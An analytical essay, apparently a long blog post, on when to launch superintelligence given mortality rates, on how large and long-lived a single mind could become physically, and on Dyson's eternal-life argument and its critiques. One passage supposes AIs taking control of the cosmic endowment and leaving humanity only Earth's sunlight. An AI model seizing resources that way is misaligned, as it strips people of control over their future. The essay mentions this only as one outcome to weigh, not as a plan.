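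A badly designed pause could do harm. It might push development into secret military programmes, or let hardware pile up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might also permanently keep the ban and the powers that came with it. Bostrom says that, for such reasons, his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also leaves out the total view, along with digital minds that matter morally, aliens, trade between superintelligences, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and other considerations he calls "arcane". He claims only to show what would be best for existing people, on fairly ordinary assumptions about what is good for them.

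### Who gains from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people may not survive a delay, and people with miserable lives have less to lose in a failed launch. Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since a delay tends to hurt the worst off most. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

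Much depends on whether we judge who is badly off by years lived so far or by total lifespan. By years lived so far, the young are worse off. Bostrom tests this measure with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug that would let them live to 50. The measure gives the 10-year-old the stronger claim, which seems wrong to Bostrom. By total lifespan, the two have equal claims, and in rich countries most older people are worse off than the young, who can expect decades of medical progress.

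Another view is that a life is like a cup, which is full after about seventy years. Extra centuries would then add little, and a failed launch would mainly harm the young, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to us because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. Even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over told researchers they would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but we can infer little from it about whether a nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as a ninetieth.

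### When the length of a life cancels

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and a person with backup copies might live for millions. The figure matters when choosing between launching now and never launching, but it hardly changes the best time to launch. With 10% safety progress and no discounting, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6% if success means living 1,400 years, or to 19.2% if it means living forever.

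Once the life after a launch is far longer than the wait, the years people spend waiting add almost nothing to the total. The expected value of waiting T years is then close to p(T) × L × e^(−mT), where p(T) is again the chance of success, L is the value of the long life and m is the fraction of people who die each year. This has the same form as the model for the cosmic endowment, with m in place of the loss rate λ. L drops out just as S did, and waiting pays while

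p'/p > m.

Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. In a population of about 8.3 billion, that makes m roughly 0.75%. If the chance of success is 80%, a year's wait therefore has to raise that chance by 0.75% of 0.80, or 0.6 percentage points.

This is 75 million times the loss rate that Christiano proposed for the cosmic endowment, and it can reverse the conclusion about whether to wait, even when the facts are the same. In the earlier example, the chance of success started at 80% and climbed slowly towards 90%, and on the total view the best wait was about 850 years. But the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year and by less each year after that, so someone who cares only about people alive now should not wait at all.

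The 0.75% figure is much lower than the 2.5% in Bostrom's models. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same risk of death every year, but most of them will die late in that period. At a constant 2.5%, 22% of the people now alive would die within a decade, compared with about 7% at the present death rate, or somewhat more as the population ages. His models therefore overstate the loss from a short delay. With a 20% risk today and 10% safety progress, the best delay in his undiscounted model is eight months. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75%, and letting the long life be very long, extends it to about ten years. The true best delay would be a little shorter because m rises as people age, but still years rather than months.

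The threshold also varies greatly with age. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, so with an 80% chance of success, waiting is worthwhile for that person if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.06 percentage points a year. For an 80-year-old with a 5% annual risk of death, waiting would have to add more than 4 points a year. The two could therefore want launch dates decades apart even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

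*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole, which risks being struck by some other catastrophe while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept risks of a few per cent. Individuals who care about their own survival should accept still larger risks, because they could also die of ordinary causes while waiting. Binder therefore warns that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that makes a launch somewhat safer could lead a selfish developer to go ahead when the launch is still far too dangerous for everyone else.

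### Slower ageing and preservation after death

The case for speed depends on m, so anything that lowers m, most obviously medicine, is a substitute for speed. Bostrom imagines that people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today, because the remaining 45 years would be only a tenth as dangerous. It might make sense to spend all 50 years on safety.

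If m fell to a tenth of its present value, or 0.075%, the chance of success in the example above would need to rise by only 0.06 percentage points a year at the start to justify waiting. The best waiting time would rise from zero to about 56 years.

The effect is smaller in Bostrom's two-stage model because he assumes that most of the safety gains come early and because he discounts the future. In one scenario, the system is ready now, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety progress slows to 5% a year after the initial burst. The best pause is then 1.3 years at present death rates. If mortality dropped to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a discount rate of 3% and 14.9 years at 1.5%.

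Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because the analogy with surgery assumes that the patient has no other treatment. A 30-year-old doesn't need superintelligence this decade if ordinary research, helped by weaker AI, has a good chance of slowing ageing before 2070. He would presumably reply that new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Those delays make a sudden fall in m unlikely over the next few years, but they are a weaker reason to rule one out over the next few decades.

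Preservation after death could lower the threshold below m without preventing any deaths. In cryonics, technicians cool a person's body or brain to a very low temperature soon after legal death, in the hope that later technology can repair it or recover the mind. If a person who dies during the wait has a chance s of returning, the expected loss from that death is only 1 − s of the long life, and the threshold becomes m × (1 − s). If s is one half, the threshold falls to 0.375%, and the chance of success would need to rise by 0.3 percentage points a year instead of 0.6.

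Nobody knows s, which is the product of the chances that the procedure keeps whatever makes someone the same person, that the storage lasts, and that a future civilisation is both able and willing to revive them. For the world as a whole, we also multiply s by the fraction of people who use preservation, which is close to zero. Preservation therefore gives a few individuals a reason to be patient but barely changes the average so far. By this arithmetic, a campaign to make it cheap and normal could justify everyone waiting longer for AI.

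### What limits a person after arrival

Someone who survives until a successful launch no longer needs to hurry. Computation doesn't limit that person either, at least at first. At 10^17 operations per second, a mind like ours uses about 4 × 10^27 operations in 1,400 years, and a computer powered by one star could perform that many in a few quadrillionths of a second. An accident would end such a life long before its supply of computation ran out.

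With backups and repair, accidents would matter less, and a person's share of computation would become the limit. If everyone now alive received an equal part of the 10^79 operations in Arbital's estimate of the cosmic endowment, each would get about 10^69. At the speed of a human brain, that is enough for 4 × 10^44 years. The stars would burn out before then, so a person could use it all only by thinking faster, making copies of themselves or becoming a much larger mind.

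Suppose a less generous arrangement, in which AIs take control of the endowment but leave humanity the sunlight that falls on the Earth. This is less than a billionth of the Sun's output and about 10^-30 of the starlight in the endowment. Divided equally, it could still power more than half a million human minds for each person now alive. Someone who wants a long, healthy life among friends could regard that as a complete success, but for someone who hopes to become a galaxy brain it is hardly different from losing everything.

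Bostrom's models do not distinguish between these outcomes, because they count years and their quality but not how much of the universe a person controls. For people with large ambitions, the terms on which they reach the long future matter far more than when they reach it. At Christiano's rate, a one-year delay reduces each survivor's share by one part in 10 billion, while a bad settlement could reduce it by a factor of a billion or more.

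The rule for waiting can include this if s now stands for the value of a person's share. Waiting is then worthwhile while p'/p + s'/s > m. An extra year of negotiation that made everyone's share 1% more valuable would be worthwhile even if it did nothing for safety, because 1% is more than m, which is 0.75%. Making the share 1% larger might not be enough. If the value of computation grew as slowly as the value of years does in Bostrom's model, a 1% larger share would be only 0.74% more valuable, and the extra year would fall just short of being worthwhile.

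### Objections

One criticism of the go/no-go model starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch could be certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then be 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch. The launch is therefore worthwhile under the model, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous. The critic adds that the original gamble is worse in one respect, because it leaves nobody alive if it fails, whereas the surviving 3% could rebuild civilisation.

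Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only that, on its stated assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. However, his paper gives the limit in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". In his later models, which add other considerations, it is usually better to wait until the risk is much lower. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing a dangerous technology is not, and that the trade leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives.

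These replies explain why the trade seems worse than the gamble, but they don't make the gamble attractive. In the later models, the best launch date can still carry a large risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching on the best date in the undiscounted model leaves a 32% chance that everyone dies. One person might reasonably take those odds for a life expectancy of more than 700 years, but a developer who launches takes them on behalf of eight billion others, many of whom would refuse.

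The surgery analogy obscures this difference because a patient can decline an operation. A comment published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that people can study which choice would serve someone's interests without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't resolve the question of consent.

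Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. That follows only if the chance was large enough. Gambling on an alchemist's elixir with a one-in-a-million chance of working would fail even the go/no-go test. But a medieval society's gamble with a real 5% chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95% chance of extinction would have passed it easily. If that society had gambled and lost, none of us would exist, and on a strict person-affecting view that would not have counted against the gamble. People who find this absurd have a reason to reject the view, whatever they think of the figures.

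Most people also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, besides caring about their own years. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. He accepts that a wish for humanity to survive is different and would need a separate analysis.

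Even a modest wish of this kind has a large effect. In the case with a 50% risk and 10% safety progress, existing people have the highest life expectancy if launch is delayed by 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. They would still expect to live more than 800 years.

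The rule can be extended to cover positions between the two views. Suppose someone values humanity's survival w times as much as long lives for everyone now alive. During a year's delay, ordinary death threatens only the long lives, so the threshold at the start of the wait falls from m to m/(1 + w). In the example where the chance of success begins at 80% and rises by 0.2 percentage points in the first year, waiting is worthwhile if w is greater than 2.

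## The case that the size of a single mind is the limit

A person who reaches a long future with a large share of its computation could use it up by making copies or raising descendants. But anyone who wants to remain one individual and keep developing has to put it into a larger mind. On the third position, this growth stops while plenty of time and matter are left.

A mind of N bits has only 2^N possible states, so an immortal mind of fixed size must eventually return to a state it has been in before. New input could then lead it to a different state from the one that followed the first time, but it couldn't know it had returned, because any memory of the earlier visit would make the state different. An immortal mind can avoid such repetition only if it keeps growing.

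### Avoiding repetition is cheap

A mind's memory needs to grow only very slowly for the mind to avoid exact repetition. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on very large computers, Sandberg (1999) points out that growth faster than the logarithm of the time elapsed is enough, because that is what a simple counter needs. Counting to 10^100 takes 100 × log2(10) = 332.2 bits, so 333 are enough, about the size of a 42-character text message. Each extra bit doubles the time the counter can run before it repeats. At the speed of a human brain, 10^17 operations per second, 10^100 steps would last 3 × 10^75 years.

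Human brains are already far larger than this. They have around 100 trillion connections, and even at one bit per connection, the number of possible states has about 30 trillion digits.

But a counter can keep changing while everything else in a life stays the same. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an immortal called Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and is looking forward to the 200,000th. Eighteen bits can number them all. In *Complex Novelty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, finds this horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the last leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones. The post is part of Fun Theory, his series on what would make a very long life worth living. One commenter replied that a program in the novel changes Peer's interests at random, so he may not have run out of better things to do. That seems right about the novel, but it leaves open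 whether such a mind would eventually run out of them.

Novelty therefore has to be understood in a stronger sense. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), a later post in the series, treats something as novel if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't cover. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008) defines interestingness more formally as the steepness of the learning curve, or how quickly an observer is getting better at compressing what it observes. By this measure, random noise is dull even though it never repeats, because it contains no pattern to learn, and the table legs are dull because Peer has already learned their pattern.

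A mind could also edit itself so that it never felt bored. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, says that technology could abolish the feeling of boredom without making a life any more interesting. Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, likewise says that infinite fun would require infinite novelty, which a mind could not get merely by switching off its ability to notice repetition. Bostrom also observes that people make some of their most fundamental discoveries in early childhood, such as that the world contains lasting objects. An adult who wanted discoveries on that scale again might need to become a different kind of mind.

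### How fast memories pile up

An immortal who wants to keep every memory needs much more than a counter. If new memories arrive at a constant rate r, the mind's size after t years is

N(t) = N₀ + rt.

Suppose, generously, that a person stores 10^14 bits per century, one for each connection in a human brain. A billion years of memories would then take up 10^21 bits, while a counter running at brain speed for the same period would need 112 bits. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, so the memories would fit into a fifth of a cubic centimetre.

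A mind's growth becomes a serious problem only if it is exponential. *Continuous Improvement* (Yudkowsky 2009) gives two reasons to expect exponential growth. First, larger brains form larger memories. If a mind records new memories at a rate proportional to its size N, then dN/dt = aN, and its size grows as e^(at). Second, people notice proportional changes more than absolute ones and soon get used to improvements, so they may want life to improve by some percentage every year.

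Yudkowsky then assumes that the value of a life grows as the cube of the brain's size and that a person wants 2% more value each year. On these assumptions, the brain has to become ten times larger every 350 years. Since the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, he concludes that such a life could last around 28,000 years.

That calculation starts from a single atom, but a human brain already contains about 10^26, which leaves enough matter for only 19,000 years of growth. The speed of light would impose an even earlier limit. The mind would need all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, around 10^68 atoms, after about 15,000 years, before anything sent from Earth could have reached the galaxy's far side. A billion times as much matter would extend the life by only about 3,100 years, so someone who insists on exponential growth would gain little from having the entire cosmic endowment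 instead of one galaxy.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that value has to take up so much room. In an exchange that Yudkowsky recounts, Hanson said he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. A mind might, for example, represent its pleasure as a number. A standard 64-bit format can hold values up to about 10^308, which would allow nearly 7,500 years of 10% annual improvement before the mind needed a longer format. But nobody knows whether storing a larger number would produce more pleasure. The format also has only 52 bits of precision, so the pleasures of an ordinary human life would eventually be lost to rounding.

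The demand for constant percentage improvement is questionable. Studies of lottery winners suggest that people return towards their earlier level of happiness after a few years, but this is true of present brains, and people in a very long future could presumably change theirs. Yudkowsky hesitates to remove the tendency to get used to good things, because doing so might be close to tampering with boredom. However, he would delete the genetic set point that some psychologists think keeps happiness near a fixed level.

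A mind could also grow more capable without recording more per year, or it could forget. One commenter suggested erasing some memories and living through a simulation of the 21st century as if for the first time. A mind of fixed size could do this forever, but each erasure would remove some of what connects one life to the next. After enough erasures, the mind would look much like a series of different people sharing the same hardware.

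The growth of a mind raises a similar doubt. Yudkowsky says he can't picture himself as a mind the size of a galaxy. He wants to live one more day, and expects to want the same tomorrow. Thousands of successive selves could each get that wish, although the first would hardly recognise the last.

He thinks linear growth could continue until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, even if people keep having children. If the population and the size of each mind both grow linearly, total demand grows as t², while the volume a civilisation can settle at close to the speed of light grows as t³. A commenter objected that a sphere of radius r can hold only about r² bits before it becomes a black hole. That is correct as an ultimate limit, but it is far above what ordinary matter spread through space could store, so it wouldn't prevent this kind of expansion.

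### Whether larger minds understand more

The other reason to grow is to understand things too hard for a smaller mind. People use up novelty as they learn, and clever people use it up faster. *Complex Novelty* gives the example of the Rubik's Cube. Someone who solves it for the first time learns general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that changes a few pieces and leaves the others alone. A second cube teaches less, and a four-dimensional version probably contains nothing as fundamental as the first.

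But clever people also have more to learn. A chimpanzee can't understand the cube at all. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees', but humans have far more than four times as many ways to enjoy themselves. Problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible, and solving one brings others into that range. A mind of N bits can represent around 2^N problems. Yudkowsky argues that even if the number worth solving grew only as N², a growing mind would have to leave nearly all of each level unexplored.

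Yudkowsky offers the Busy Beaver problem as evidence that deep insights might never run out. The problem is to find the longest time that a simple computer program of a given size can run before it stops. The answers for programs with one to four internal states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five states the answer is 47,176,870, which was a conjecture when he wrote and was proved in 2024. No single program can find the answer for every size, so each larger size may require a new idea. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. A commenter complained that solving one irrelevant mathematical problem after another is no better than carving table legs. The example doesn't answer that complaint, because it shows that there will always be something left to learn but not that anyone would want to learn it.

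The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain, so no truth requires a bigger mind. Computers are universal in a similar way, since any general-purpose computer can run another's programs if it has enough time and storage. A superior mind could therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and technology can give us more of both. Yudkowsky attributes much the same belief to Egan and thinks it explains Peer's predicament.

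The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't settle the disagreement, because Deutsch can reply that there is a single threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. A counterexample would have to be an idea that some mind understands but no human could, even with unlimited patience and notes, and it is hard to see how a human would recognise one.

For an immortal, the practical difference is smaller than it looks. If an explanation takes up 10^18 bits and a person reads 50 bits a second, reading it once would take about 630 million years. An immortal has the time, but would forget the beginning long before reaching the end, and so would need to keep notes, then notes on the notes. If Deutsch is right, there is no threshold, but the immortal still needs memory, much of which can be in a library outside the mind.

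Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, takes a position between the two in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). He agrees with Deutsch that beyond a low threshold all computing systems are capable of equally sophisticated computation. But he argues that brains have the narrower task of reducing a large amount of information to a few decisions. They can do this only where the world has regularities that let them predict an outcome without working through every step.

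Bigger brains could use more of these regularities. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might manage millions of concepts. Adults can keep five to seven items in working memory, so a mind with room for more could follow more deeply nested sentences. It could also spot analogies between fields that no one person has time to learn. Wolfram expects a larger brain to reach higher levels of abstraction, but says no finite brain could reach them all, because there will always be new knowledge that takes a long computation to reach from the old.

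In his experience, though, higher abstractions mostly don't feel different in kind once he understands them. People get used to one level, often over months or years, and can then move to the next. He thinks some of this takes education and some requires a more capable brain. His evidence comes mainly from the behaviour of artificial neural networks and from decades of designing a programming language, so his view is informed speculation. If he is right, a mind that stopped growing would miss a great deal, but most of what it missed would resemble what it already knew.

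### What physics allows one mind

In his review, Sandberg considers how large and powerful a single mind could be. People call the larger designs, computers at least the size of a planet, "Jupiter brains". He starts with the limits on the parts. Molecular memory needs around ten atoms per bit, and molecular components can't switch more than about 10^15 times a second, because faster switching takes more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. The matter in neutron stars might in theory store up to 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre, but nobody knows whether it can form the stable structures this would require. Once the parts are as small and fast as they can be, a mind can become more powerful only by adding more of them.

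Gravity limits how much matter can go into one solid object. Sandberg estimates that a diamond ball would begin to crush itself at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, roughly one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density would allow a ball twice as wide and four times as massive, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

Heat is often a tighter limit, because a ball's volume grows faster than its surface. A ball that gives off P watts per cubic metre and must stay below 1,000 K can have a radius of at most 170/P kilometres. A human brain gives off about 20 watts from 1.3 litres, or some 15,000 watts per cubic metre. A solid ball producing heat at that density could have a radius of only 11 metres. Separate radiators and reversible computing would both help. Supplying the energy is easier than getting rid of the heat, at least for a civilisation with fusion power or a star.

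Zeus, one of Sandberg's worked designs, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in a picosecond, so each can work as a unit while its parts switch a trillion times a second. Each node has about a hundred links to others, one of them long-distance. Fusion reactors outside the ball supply the power.

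Almost all of Zeus is wiring. The nodes form a layer about 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the cables that fill the interior take up 2,200 times as much space. If the number of nodes grows as r³ and the length of the long cables as r, the volume of wiring grows as r⁴, while the volume of the ball grows only as r³. A larger mind therefore has to devote a larger share of its volume to wiring or make do with fewer connections between distant parts.

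Sandberg puts the number of nodes at 5 × 10^37, but the dimensions he lists give about 5 × 10^28, so his totals for speed and memory are too high. With the smaller number and one processor per node, Zeus could perform about 5 × 10^40 operations a second. If it used the nodes for storage instead, it could hold about 7 × 10^45 bits, enough for 7 × 10^33 years of memories at the rate assumed earlier.

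To stay at 4 K, just above the temperature of space, Zeus could radiate only ten billion watts, about as much power as half a billion human brains use. That is enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second, or one for every 200 million operations, so nearly all of its computation would have to be reversible.

### How long a thought takes

The remaining constraint is the speed of light. Sandberg compares the size of a system with the distance a signal can travel in one step of its components. The ratio is about 1 for a human brain, whose signals travel at around 100 metres per second and whose neurons need about a millisecond per step. For Zeus it is around 40 billion, so a node could switch tens of billions of times before a signal arrived from the other side.

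In *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?* (Nautilus), the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin estimates that signals could cross a human brain 2 trillion times in a lifetime. If a coherent thought takes 0.3 seconds, signals can cross the brain about 300 times during it. The table shows what happens if larger minds need as many crossings as we do. Signals travel at the speed of light in every case except the human one.

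| Mind | One crossing | A thought (300 crossings) | A lifetime (2 trillion crossings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 0.3 seconds | 63 years |
| Earth-sized | 43 milliseconds | 13 seconds | 2,700 years |
| Shell as wide as the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 3.5 days | 63 million years |
| Galaxy-sized | 100,000 years | 30 million years | 2 × 10^17 years |

An Earth-sized mind would be slow by our standards but still recognisable as a thinker. It could think as fast as we do if each thought needed signals to cross it only a few times. Since a human mind acts as a whole over some hundreds of milliseconds, Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind could extend up to 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it below normal speed.

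A galaxy-sized mind would think very slowly. Laughlin says that signals have had time to cross the Milky Way only about 10,000 times since it formed. Ten billion years at 100,000 years per crossing gives closer to 100,000, but signals cross a human brain that many times in 100 seconds. If the galaxy had always been a single brain, it would so far have done the equivalent of less than two minutes of human thinking. This is a good reason to doubt that such a mind already exists, but a weaker objection to building one in the very distant future, particularly for a civilisation that planned to compute slowly anyway to save energy. A lifetime of 2 × 10^17 years would still be at least a thousand times as long as the stars will last.

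Sandberg sees a way to lessen the problem. Human brains already leave most fast reactions to local systems, and people often believe they consciously chose something that a lower level had begun several hundred milliseconds earlier. A very large mind might have many more such levels, with fast local parts doing most of the processing and slow higher levels experiencing the results as their own. Each star system in a galaxy brain could then think at its own pace while the top level changed its mind every few million years.

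A galaxy brain might not still be one mind. Wolfram thinks brains work by reducing everything to a single stream of decisions, and that in nature, several streams come from several animals. He also argues that each brain has its own patterns of activity, so two brains can't usefully exchange them in raw form and must put their thoughts into something like words. Parts of a galaxy brain that had spent 100,000 years learning different things would presumably have the same difficulty, and would communicate much as separate people do by letter.

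### One dense core or many minds

A civilisation with a fixed amount of computing matter has to choose how finely to divide it. Suppose it splits one large ball into n³ smaller ones, each 1/n as wide and just as dense. The total number of operations per second stays the same, but signals cross each small ball in 1/n of the time. If each thought still takes the same number of crossings, the small minds together have n⁴ times as many thoughts, and each thought uses 1/n⁴ as much computation. If n is 10, a thousand small minds would have ten thousand times as many thoughts as the single large one. They would also have ten times the total surface area, which would make them easier to cool.

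Physically, a dense core is better for problems that need a lot of information in one place, while separate minds are better for work that divides easily. Sandberg's second design, a swarm of machines around a star, could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, but signals between its distant parts would take eleven minutes on average. He suggests combining the two, using cold, dense balls to store information and the swarm to process it. The choice between one mind and many also depends on whether larger minds are worth more per unit of computation.

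A civilisation of many minds can live wherever it finds matter, but a single growing mind has to bring the matter or its energy home. Because a round trip covers the distance twice, the mind could retrieve resources only from galaxies within half the radius of the cosmic endowment, or about 8 billion light-years. That region has an eighth of the endowment's volume, so the mind could retrieve at most 12.5% of the resources.

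The practical share is smaller. A reply from the very edge would take for ever to arrive, and the expansion of space would have drained its energy. Settlers would also need perhaps a billion years or more to dismantle stars and beam the energy home. A radius of 7 billion light-years gives 7.6% of the endowment, and one of 5 billion gives 2.8%. If only a third of the mass in the smaller volume arrived as usable energy, the share would be about 1%. A range of 1% to 8% seems reasonable, but it rests on simple geometry and guesses about engineering that nobody has attempted.

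The effect of losing 92% to 99% of the endowment depends on how the mind grows. If running out of matter were what ended the mind's life, the loss would shorten a life of linear growth by a factor of 12 to 100. With the exponential growth in Yudkowsky's example, it would shorten the life by only 400 to 700 years.

Even the retrievable part couldn't all go into one compact mind. The stars in 1% of the endowment have enough mass to form a black hole if packed within a radius of about half a million light-years. A mind that collected that much would have to store most of it across a region wider than the Milky Way and think in a small core.

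## How much computation a civilisation could ever perform

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation with a finite store of energy could go on thinking for ever. If it thought more slowly as the universe cooled, and slept for longer between bursts of activity, its total energy use could stay finite.

### Infinite experience from finite energy

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised and not on its material, so life could move into whatever form suits the cold. He then proposed that if someone copies a living creature, dividing all its energies and the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor, the copy will have the same experiences, slowed by that factor. This scaling rule is plausible because quantum mechanics ties the rate at which anything changes to its energy, but no experiment can yet test it.

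Under this rule, a creature at half the temperature lives half as fast. It also uses half as much energy per moment of experience, because each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, and removing that entropy takes less heat at a lower temperature, T. The energy per moment is kQT, and the energy per second of clock time is proportional to T². Dyson estimated Q at 10^23 bits for one person, assuming a moment lasts one second, and at 10^33 bits for all of humanity.

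If the temperature falls with time as t^(−p), total experience is proportional to the integral of t^(−p), which grows without limit if p is at most 1. Total energy is proportional to the integral of t^(−2p), which stays finite if p is more than 1/2. Any p above 1/2 and up to 1 would seem to allow unlimited experience on a finite amount of energy.

The difficulty is waste heat. At very low temperatures, the most power a body can radiate is proportional to the cube of its temperature and to the number of electrons in it, so as it cools, the heat it can radiate falls faster than the heat it produces. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, could not stay colder than about 10^-21 K. At that temperature it would use energy at a fixed rate and eventually run out.

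His solution was hibernation. The society is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T, and its radiator keeps losing heat while it sleeps. Average heat production then falls as T³, as does the rate at which the radiator can lose heat. Total experience becomes proportional to the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. Total energy use becomes proportional to the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite if p is more than 1/3. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore allows infinite experience on finite energy.

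Dyson chose to have the society's temperature fall as t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. A society as complex as ours, starting now, could then last for ever on about 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. But its experience would grow only as t^(1/4), so the universe would have to become ten thousand times older for the society to experience ten times as much. By then it would be at about 10 K and awake 3% of the time.

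Dyson also wanted such a society to keep its memories, since immortality with a finite memory seemed to him hardly worth having. The number of atoms available limits digital memory, but an analogue memory, such as the angle between two stars, could hold more digits as the stars moved apart. Its capacity would grow as the logarithm of time, which is roughly how fast a simple counter must grow to avoid repeating itself. Distant societies could also keep in touch by radio. Dyson explained in a later interview that their messages would carry fewer and fewer bits per year, but the societies would have unlimited time to wait for them.

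### Why a cosmological constant stops it

Dyson wrote about a universe whose expansion does not speed up. In 1999, soon after astronomers found that ours does, the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that his scheme fails.

The simplest explanation of the acceleration is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands. In such a universe the event horizon settles at a fixed distance, and quantum theory predicts that it emits faint radiation at a fixed temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10^-30 K. A body can't stay colder than this without a refrigerator that uses energy. It also can't draw power from the radiation, because cooling the body down again takes more energy than the radiation supplied.

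That sets a minimum energy of kQT for each moment of experience. Because T can no longer fall towards zero, a store of E joules can support at most E/(kQT) moments, however the society arranges its sleep. For humanity as a whole, the minimum is about 4 × 10^-20 joules per moment. A store of 10^44 joules, like that of the two civilisations in the opening example, would support almost 10^56 years of shared experience.

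On Dyson's scaling rule, one second of experience at the coldest temperature takes 3.6 × 10^24 years of clock time. If protons decay after 10^34 years, the lower end of current estimates, a society that stayed at that temperature throughout would experience about 90 years before its atoms fell apart. It would do much better to run warmer, even though that would waste some of its energy.

Krauss and Starkman also claim more broadly that no expanding universe allows eternal life. They first argue that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, even if its universe contained an infinite amount. Machines that use short-range forces can each sweep only a limited volume per year, and the matter they collect keeps thinning out as the universe expands. Gravity can gather matter from further away, but beyond some distance the expansion overcomes it. The exception is a flat universe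 dominated by matter, where ever larger regions can go on collapsing, but these regions become black holes with the civilisation inside them. Gathering an unlimited amount of background radiation would require a collector that started with about ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe.

Their next objection concerns the alarm clock needed to wake the sleepers. A clock that obeys Dyson's rule has its own minimum temperature and uses energy while it ticks. Every clock also breaks eventually, and nobody is awake to mend it. This argument is less decisive than the one from temperature. Sandberg and colleagues cite their own result that a system can have a lasting chance of surviving for ever if it adds backup copies at a logarithmic rate. But the matter this requires grows without limit, though slowly, so it can't save a civilisation with a fixed supply.

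A system of fixed size has gaps between its energy levels. Once it cools until its thermal energy is much smaller than these gaps, it can hardly radiate, and it freezes into its lowest state. It has only finitely many lower states to step down through, so it can't perform infinitely many operations that give off heat.

Dyson enjoyed the dispute, calling it a "friendly battle" in a talk abstract, NASA's *Life in the Universe*, and writing that being contradicted was much better than being ignored. He eventually replied, in Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, that his critics were right about digital life but that analogue life could still survive. A mind made of a vast dust cloud could spread out as it cooled, which would narrow the gaps between its energy levels. Krauss and Starkman had themselves mentioned growing as the only way around the problem, though they thought it would cause other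 problems.

This is a reasonable answer to the broader claim, but it doesn't help in a universe with a cosmological constant, where the cloud could never usefully spread beyond the event horizon or cool below the horizon's temperature. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is constant, unlimited time doesn't bring unlimited experience.

### Several figures near 10^120

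In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman tried to estimate the finite amount of computation a civilisation could ever perform. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads out at nearly the speed of light, turns the matter it meets into radiation and beams the radiation home. The machines might convert the matter by squeezing it into tiny black holes, which evaporate almost at once. As with the single growing mind, they can't bring home anything from beyond half the distance to the horizon.

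They concluded that 3.5 × 10^67 joules could reach home, one sixty-fourth of the energy in matter now inside the horizon. This is probably too low, because their integral reduces the density of matter as space expands without enlarging the volume that contains it. Correcting this roughly triples the energy, which hardly affects what follows.

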